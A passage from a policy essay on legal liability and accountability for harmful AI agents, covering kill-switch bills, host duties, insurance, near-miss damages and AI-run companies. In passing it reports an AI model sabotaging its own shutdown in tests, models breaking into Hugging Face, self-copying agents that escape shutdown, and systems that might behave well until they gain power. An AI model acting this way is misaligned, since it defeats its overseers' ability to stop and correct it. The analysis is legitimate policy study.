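
### Two of three companies have disappeared

Joint and several liability is probably the oldest remedy for a missing defendant. Suppose three companies' agents together cause a $900,000 loss, and a court finds the companies equally at fault. One company is bankrupt, and another cannot be identified.

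| Rule | The remaining company pays | The victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $0 |
| Proportional fault | $300,000 | $600,000 |

Under the first rule, the remaining company can try to recover $300,000 from each of the others. A claim against a bankrupt company is usually worth little, so the remaining company will bear most of the loss even though it was only one-third at fault. The argument for the rule is that otherwise the victim, who was not at fault at all, would bear the unrecovered shares. The company also had some choice over whose agents its own agent worked with, and it is more likely than the victim to have records that identify the missing operator.

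The objection is that victims will look for the richest company with any connection to the accident. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason, for example by applying it only to defendants who bear more than half of the fault. Here that limit would cut the payment to $300,000.

The AI LEAD Act says that a developer and deployer who both contributed may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that either company can be made to pay for all the harm, but this wording may limit each to its own share. The institute's product bill is clearer. Everybody whose conduct was a direct enough cause is liable for the whole harm, and a defendant who pays can claim contributions from the rest. The bill also cancels any contract that requires another company to indemnify the developer, so a developer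 would have to show that a deployer had contributed to the harm before it could get any money back.

### Can a kill switch reach downloaded copies?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the power to cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut a system down completely (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow, restrict or stop a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

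OpenAI could already have stopped its models at Hugging Face, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. The bill's other duties might have helped more. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* notes that the bill would make companies report incidents and preserve forensic records. Penalties would go to the government, so a victim would still have to sue for compensation.

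A developer could obey a shutdown order for a released model by closing its own service and removing the download page, but this wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. Building an off switch into the model wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone running a copy could block the shutdown signal or remove the software that receives it. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would therefore effectively ban those it covered from releasing weights. Limiting the requirement to copies on the developer's own machines would avoid that ban but leave downloaded models unaffected.

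The bill's thresholds make the second problem worse. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that gives its model away may earn far less from it and so escape the duty, even though such models are the hardest to stop.

### Hosts that have been warned

The company that owns the machines is usually the one that could stop a downloaded copy. Making a cloud company pay for everything its customers do would be unreasonable, since it can't read all their work and shouldn't. A fairer rule would make it liable only if it received a credible warning about an agent and failed to act in time.

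The United States already has a duty of this kind for intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, according to Axios. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the act as the only enacted law among the federal AI measures it includes.

A similar deadline could help with agents that copy themselves, but only if somebody notices the copies soon enough. In the earlier example, hosts had to keep a copy's average life below five weeks. They would manage this if victims took four weeks to recognise and report a copy and the host removed it within two days. If victims took six weeks, the population would grow even if every host acted immediately.

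The rule would also tempt hosts to remove services before checking whether a complaint is true. A host might owe large damages if it ignored a true warning, but would lose only one customer if it acted on a false one. A travel firm could therefore get a rival's booking assistant shut down by reporting it. Hosts should have to restore a service quickly if its operator identifies itself and answers the complaint, and people who file false reports should pay for the damage.

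The institute's product bill would count download sites as distributors, because they make models available to others in the course of business. A site like Hugging Face could take down a dangerous model after a warning, which would at least stop new downloads from that site. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another route, a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would, after two years, repeal Section 230, the law that protects American websites from most liability for what their users post. Repeal seems very broad for such a narrow problem, because it would expose far more than AI hosts to liability.

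### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance deals with deployers who can't pay, such as the small travel firm that had no reason to buy the $5,000 check. If it had to insure against the full $1 million harm, a premium that matched the expected harm would be $20,000 a year without the check and $10,000 with it. The firm would buy the check to save $10,000 a year on the premium. It would give up the assistant if its income from the assistant didn't cover the check and the premium.

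This works only if the insurer can tell whether the check exists, and it works less well when every client uses the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel firms, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 20 claims a year, and $35 million would nearly always cover them. If a single flaw in a shared model hits all the firms together, the average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year it happens.

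In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A deployer therefore can't assume that its ordinary policy will pay for an agent's mistakes. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, began in 2025 to offer cover, through a company called Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A law that made insurance compulsory before enough insurers were willing to sell it would in practice ban small deployers.

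A bond is simpler. The operator deposits money before launching an agent, and victims can claim on it even if the operator disappears. It suits self-copying agents, because a host could ask for proof of the bond before renting out a machine. But the amount is hard to set. If ten copies each cause $100 of harm a week and their number grows by 5% a week, a $100,000 bond runs out after about 36 weeks. And like insurance, a bond covers only operators who obey the rule requiring it.

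Haykel also describes a no-fault fund, which would compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. If AI companies or large deployers paid for it, it could help the customer even if nobody finds the unknown person. She would still have to show that an AI agent caused her loss. A flat levy would also do little to prevent harm, because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one.

### Should companies pay extra for near misses?

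Neither insurance nor a bond can cover a harm larger than the whole insurance market. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law must change before AI companies will answer for catastrophic risks. Weil's best-known idea, from academic work in 2024, is to collect some of the damages before a catastrophe happens. When a company's AI causes a modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

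Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million per test. A company with $10 billion in assets can pay at most $10 billion, so it expects to pay only $10 million per test. If one test in ten also leads to a minor break-in, a court could add $900 million to the damages for each break-in. This would add an average of $90 million per test, bringing the company's expected payment to the full $100 million.

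This addresses the problem that liability for a catastrophe comes due only after it has happened, when nobody can pay. But the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $9 million rather than $900 million. American constitutional law also generally disfavours punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual loss, and $900 million for a $1 million break-in would be 900 times the loss.

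The effect on disclosure worries me more. OpenAI linked itself to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic found the false police tip in its own logs. A company that expected a $900 million penalty for such a discovery might search its logs less carefully. Near-miss damages would need to come with a duty to keep and search records, and a large discount for companies that report themselves.

### Which of the four conditions would each measure repair?

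| Measure | Finding the responsible party | Proving its part | Stopping the system | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | Yes, if the victim knows which model it was | Easier under bills that require records or allow inferences | Only where the developer hosts the model | Usually, up to the company's assets |
| Joint and several liability | One responsible company is enough | The victim needn't prove how much each contributed | No | Yes, if that company is solvent |
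| Host liability after notice | Perhaps, from the host's customer records | Little help | Yes, on the host's machines | Only if the host ignored the warning |
| Kill switch duty | No | Preserved records would help | Yes, on the developer's machines | No |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Only for operators who comply | No | No, though insurers may demand precautions | Yes, up to the limit |
| Near-miss damages | No | No | No, but they encourage earlier precautions | Partly, by charging before a catastrophe |
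| No-fault fund | Not needed | Only that an AI caused the loss | No | Yes, while the money lasts |

Payment is the easiest condition to repair, because the money can come from someone who had nothing to do with the accident. It is harder to find someone other than the operator who can stop an agent. If the model runs on rented machines, the host can stop it, so I would put a duty on hosts to act on warnings ahead of a kill switch for developers. None of these measures gives anyone a way to shut down a small model on a home computer, so even if a fund repaid the customer's $2,000, the agent could cancel someone else's trip the same evening.

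## Could the AI system itself be made to answer?

When an AI agent cancels a customer's trip and a fund repays her, the agent loses nothing. Some legal scholars would therefore let courts act against the AI system as well as the people behind it. The customer could sue the system by name, and the court could repay her with the system's money.

Holding an AI system accountable does not require believing that it is conscious. The law already treats companies as persons because it is useful to let them own property, sign contracts and appear in court. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed. An AI system could therefore face penalties without gaining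 a right to vote. Arbel and colleagues assume only that AI agents behave as if they had goals and adjust when circumstances change, which even bacteria do.

### A company with human owners and AI managers

Arbel and colleagues call their proposal the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it:

1. One or more humans register the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A change of owner takes effect only when the public register records it.
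2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can then sign contracts, spend the A-corp's money and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager gives other agents narrower credentials, which other businesses check against the register before dealing with them.
4. If an agent does harm, the victim sues the A-corp, and a court can seize what the A-corp owns.

An A-corp couldn't argue, as an employer sometimes can, that one of its agents had acted for its own purposes, because the law would recognise only the A-corp and not the agents inside it. This might help the competitor whose unpublished prices an agent read with a stolen password, since the break-in could count as the A-corp's own act even if the travel firm had been careful.

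Under this scheme, however, the law would attribute an act to an A-corp only if the act carried its certificate. That works for contracts, since a hotel can refuse an unsigned booking, but an agent that breaks in with a stolen password has no reason to sign what it does. The rule would have to cover whatever an agent does on computers that the A-corp pays for, signed or not. The competitor would then need the host's records to prove whose agent it was.

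Recognising A-corps would be a smaller legal step than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues would avoid blockchains, because their designers often want to keep users anonymous and governments out, while an A-corp is meant to do the opposite.

### Would an A-corp police its own agents?

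The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would control their own agents with little help from the state. An AI agent can't run without computing power, and the A-corp would hold the money that pays for it. A manager that gave full control to an agent with different goals could lose everything.

Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up cars to the airport but not buy a ticket, and allow it more as trust grows. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would have fairly consistent goals (the "thick identity" that the law needs), and they would avoid fines, which would leave them less money to spend on those goals.

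This reasoning assumes that an agent needs an A-corp to get computing and customers. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing to prefer registered buyers, whom they can sue. But a seller that is paid in advance has little need to sue, and an agent running on a hacked computer doesn't need to buy computing. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because a pedestrian never chooses to deal with the AI-driven car that hits her, agents may lie about who they are, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. They would therefore make registration compulsory for agents that take significant economic actions. Businesses would have to check it, and might share liability if they didn't. So the claim that A-corps would police themselves depends on banks, hosts and shops turning unregistered agents away.

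It also assumes that losing assets affects how an agent behaves. Arbel and colleagues say that an agent needn't fear a penalty, only recognise that it can achieve less without money. They built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. That is some evidence, but real penalties arrive late. If the travel firm tells an agent to fill a hotel by Friday, a judgment two years later won't affect whether it succeeds.

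Competition might not remove such agents either. Suppose an A-corp gains $100 each time it cheats a customer and pays $2,000 each time a victim traces the fraud to it. If victims trace one case in 50, each fraud costs it $40 on average, and it grows faster than its honest rivals. If they trace one in ten, each fraud costs it $200 on average, and it loses money. Competition therefore favours law-abiding A-corps only if victims can already trace the dishonest ones fairly often.

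Arbel and colleagues note that human owners who dislike what the AI managers do with the money might take it out as dividends and close the A-corp. That would leave less for a victim to claim.

### What could a court seize?

An A-corp helps only if somebody registers the agent. Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that pays for its own servers and is still running years after its owner died. They compare it to a ship, which can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating money or "arrest" its software.

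Arresting a ship works well because the ship is valuable and can only be in one port at a time. Its owner usually wants it back enough to put up security for the claim. Software may be worth very little. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, nobody will pay for a file that anyone can download. Arresting one copy also leaves the others running, and the computers they run on belong to hosts that may have done nothing wrong.

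Money is a better target, but how easily a court can reach it depends on where the copies keep it. Suppose the 135 copies in the earlier example have $13,500 between them. If it is all in one wallet, a single order could secure the customer's $2,000, provided someone, such as the issuer of the digital currency, can freeze the wallet. If each copy keeps its own $100, the court has to reach 20 of them. A web address or an account with a payment company may also be worth seizing, because an agent can't replace it as easily as it can replace a copy.

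There is some evidence that deleting one copy of a system wouldn't deter the others. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that some systems treat the existence of other copies as a kind of survival.

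An A-corp avoids the counting problem as long as its agents stay inside it. A court would seize the A-corp's registered assets, however many copies shared them, and an agent that copied itself would have to split the same money among more copies.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a simpler version of the idea. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to amend the country's companies law, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, quotes the definition of an "automated company": a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada"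 in its name.

El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentine law currently makes no provision for a company without people behind it. María Eugenia Lafuente, a lawyer at the advisory firm BDO, told The Herald, a Buenos Aires newspaper, that the proposed law would be the first of its kind in the world.

It is less clear who would own these companies. The definition only removes the need for staff, so a company with one human shareholder and no employees would fit it. But President Javier Milei wrote in the Financial Times that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required" (quoted in Stevens, 2026, *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?*). PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports from the same article that companies must disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people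 who really own them. A company with no human shareholders might have nobody to disclose.

The company would pay from its own assets for the harm its agents did. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of that rule in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), but doubt that victims could use it. As they read it, the bill provides no register of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim may not know which company's agent did the harm. They call the compulsory name "a label, not a leash". The Next Web (2026) cites legal commentary that a human director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what it does.

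The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. He also pointed out that AI executives would face no criminal liability (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). The president's office replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that Harari's book *Sapiens* praises limited liability companies. That is a fair debating point, but the companies in the book had human managers who could go to prison.

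Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, defended it before a Senate committee in June, where it met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until August, when the government's allies revived it (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). On 2 October it was still in committee, according to Abel. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies. Its title refers to "human responsibility", and its summary mentions identifying the real owners.

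### Who could hide behind an artificial person?

Air Canada lost its case because the tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this argument remarkable, but it might have been ordinary under company law if the airline could have registered the chatbot as a company.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) made the best-known case against artificial persons of this kind in *Of, for, and by the people*. They warned that people could use an artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone it harmed might have no effective way to hold it to account. Something similar has happened without AI. The International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that creditors couldn't collect the debts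 from the governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

The travel firm could do this on a smaller scale. Suppose it has $5 million in assets and moves its booking assistant into an A-corp with $50,000, which now sells the trips. The firm faces the same fault as before, which could cancel 500 trips worth $2,000 each, and the same choice about a $5,000 check that would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%:

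| | The firm runs the assistant itself | An A-corp with $50,000 runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if the fault occurs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Most that each customer can recover | $2,000 | $100 |
| Yearly saving from the check | $10,000 | $500 |
| Is the check worth $5,000? | Yes | No |

Arbel and colleagues nonetheless favour limited liability by default, partly because it would encourage people to register. They reply that owners would still lose their investment, and that courts can already go further. A court may hold owners personally liable if they gave a company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Owners who ordered wrongdoing would remain liable, as would anyone who negligently built a harmful system. If experience showed that this wasn't enough, they would accept unlimited liability. But the customers would first have to persuade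 a court that $50,000 was too little. It would be simpler to require $1 million of insurance before the A-corp could register.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. They could also move to whichever country scrutinized them least. LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp would have named human owners, and that countries could deny computing and market access to companies that didn't meet their standards. This deals fairly well with anonymous companies but less well with a criminal who pays a stand-in to register as the owner, although the police could still question the stand-in.

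Critics also worry that blaming the machine excuses the people who made it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants the law to treat AI systems as products rather than persons. Arbel and colleagues respond that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have abandoned it.

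The Walmart example supports holding an AI system liable in addition to the humans, as the A-corp's proponents propose, but it offers little support for limiting the owner's liability. Walmart risks all its assets for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whereas the owner of an A-corp would risk only a stake in it. A legislature could keep the idea's benefits by making the A-corp an additional defendant without reducing the deployer's or developer's liability.

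Another objection, from AI safety research, is that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to get away with misbehaving, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power by letting it accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. They also expect other A-corps to help stop it, because those A-corps would benefit from orderly trade. This is reassuring only while courts can enforce their orders, and the objection is about a system strong enough to ignore them.

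### Limits built into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong accept that an A-corp would close the accountability gap by giving victims somebody to address. But the incapacitation gap would remain, because punishing the owners doesn't stop agents that run on downloaded models and machines the owners can't reach. The owners might become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. That seems less unfair if they launched the system knowing they wouldn't be able to stop it.

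Hu and Rong's alternative is to build limits into the infrastructure that agents use. Such limits don't depend on obedience, just as a barrier between lanes works even on drivers who have never heard of the rule. They discuss two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 would create registers of agents' identities, reputations and verified work, and other users couldn't find an agent that wasn't registered. ERC-8183 would hold a payment until an evaluator confirmed that the job was done.

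The second standard could have protected the customer who paid $2,000 on an ownerless agent's website for a trip the agent never booked. The system would have held her money until the evaluator confirmed the booking. Without that confirmation, the agent would have received nothing, and she wouldn't have needed to find anyone to sue. But the evaluator has to be honest, and an agent that could choose its own evaluator might choose an accomplice.

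A limit like this protects only people who deal with the agent through that system. It wouldn't help someone whose account the agent had broken into, and it doesn't compensate anyone. Hu and Rong describe both standards as early experiments not yet in wide use, and they warn that agents could move to a blockchain with looser rules.

Hu and Rong have a deeper doubt about who would authorise the limits. A fire exit is also a limit built into a structure, but it has democratic authority because elected governments adopt building codes. The rules of a blockchain may instead come from processor makers, software maintainers or holders of digital tokens, whose voting power often depends on their wealth. Bad rules could also be hard to correct, because the permanence that prevents tampering would stop the public from changing them. Hu and Rong would require legitimate authority, openness, a way to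 challenge the rules and protection against domination by any one group. They think no existing proposal fully achieves this.

Legislatures may have more power here than that suggests because, as Hu and Rong point out, the people who build the infrastructure are fewer and easier to find than the people who run agents on it. A law could require companies that make sealed processors to build in a way for a court to stop a job. An elected legislature would then have authorised the limit, at least in one country. But another government could use the same mechanism to silence a dissident's agent.
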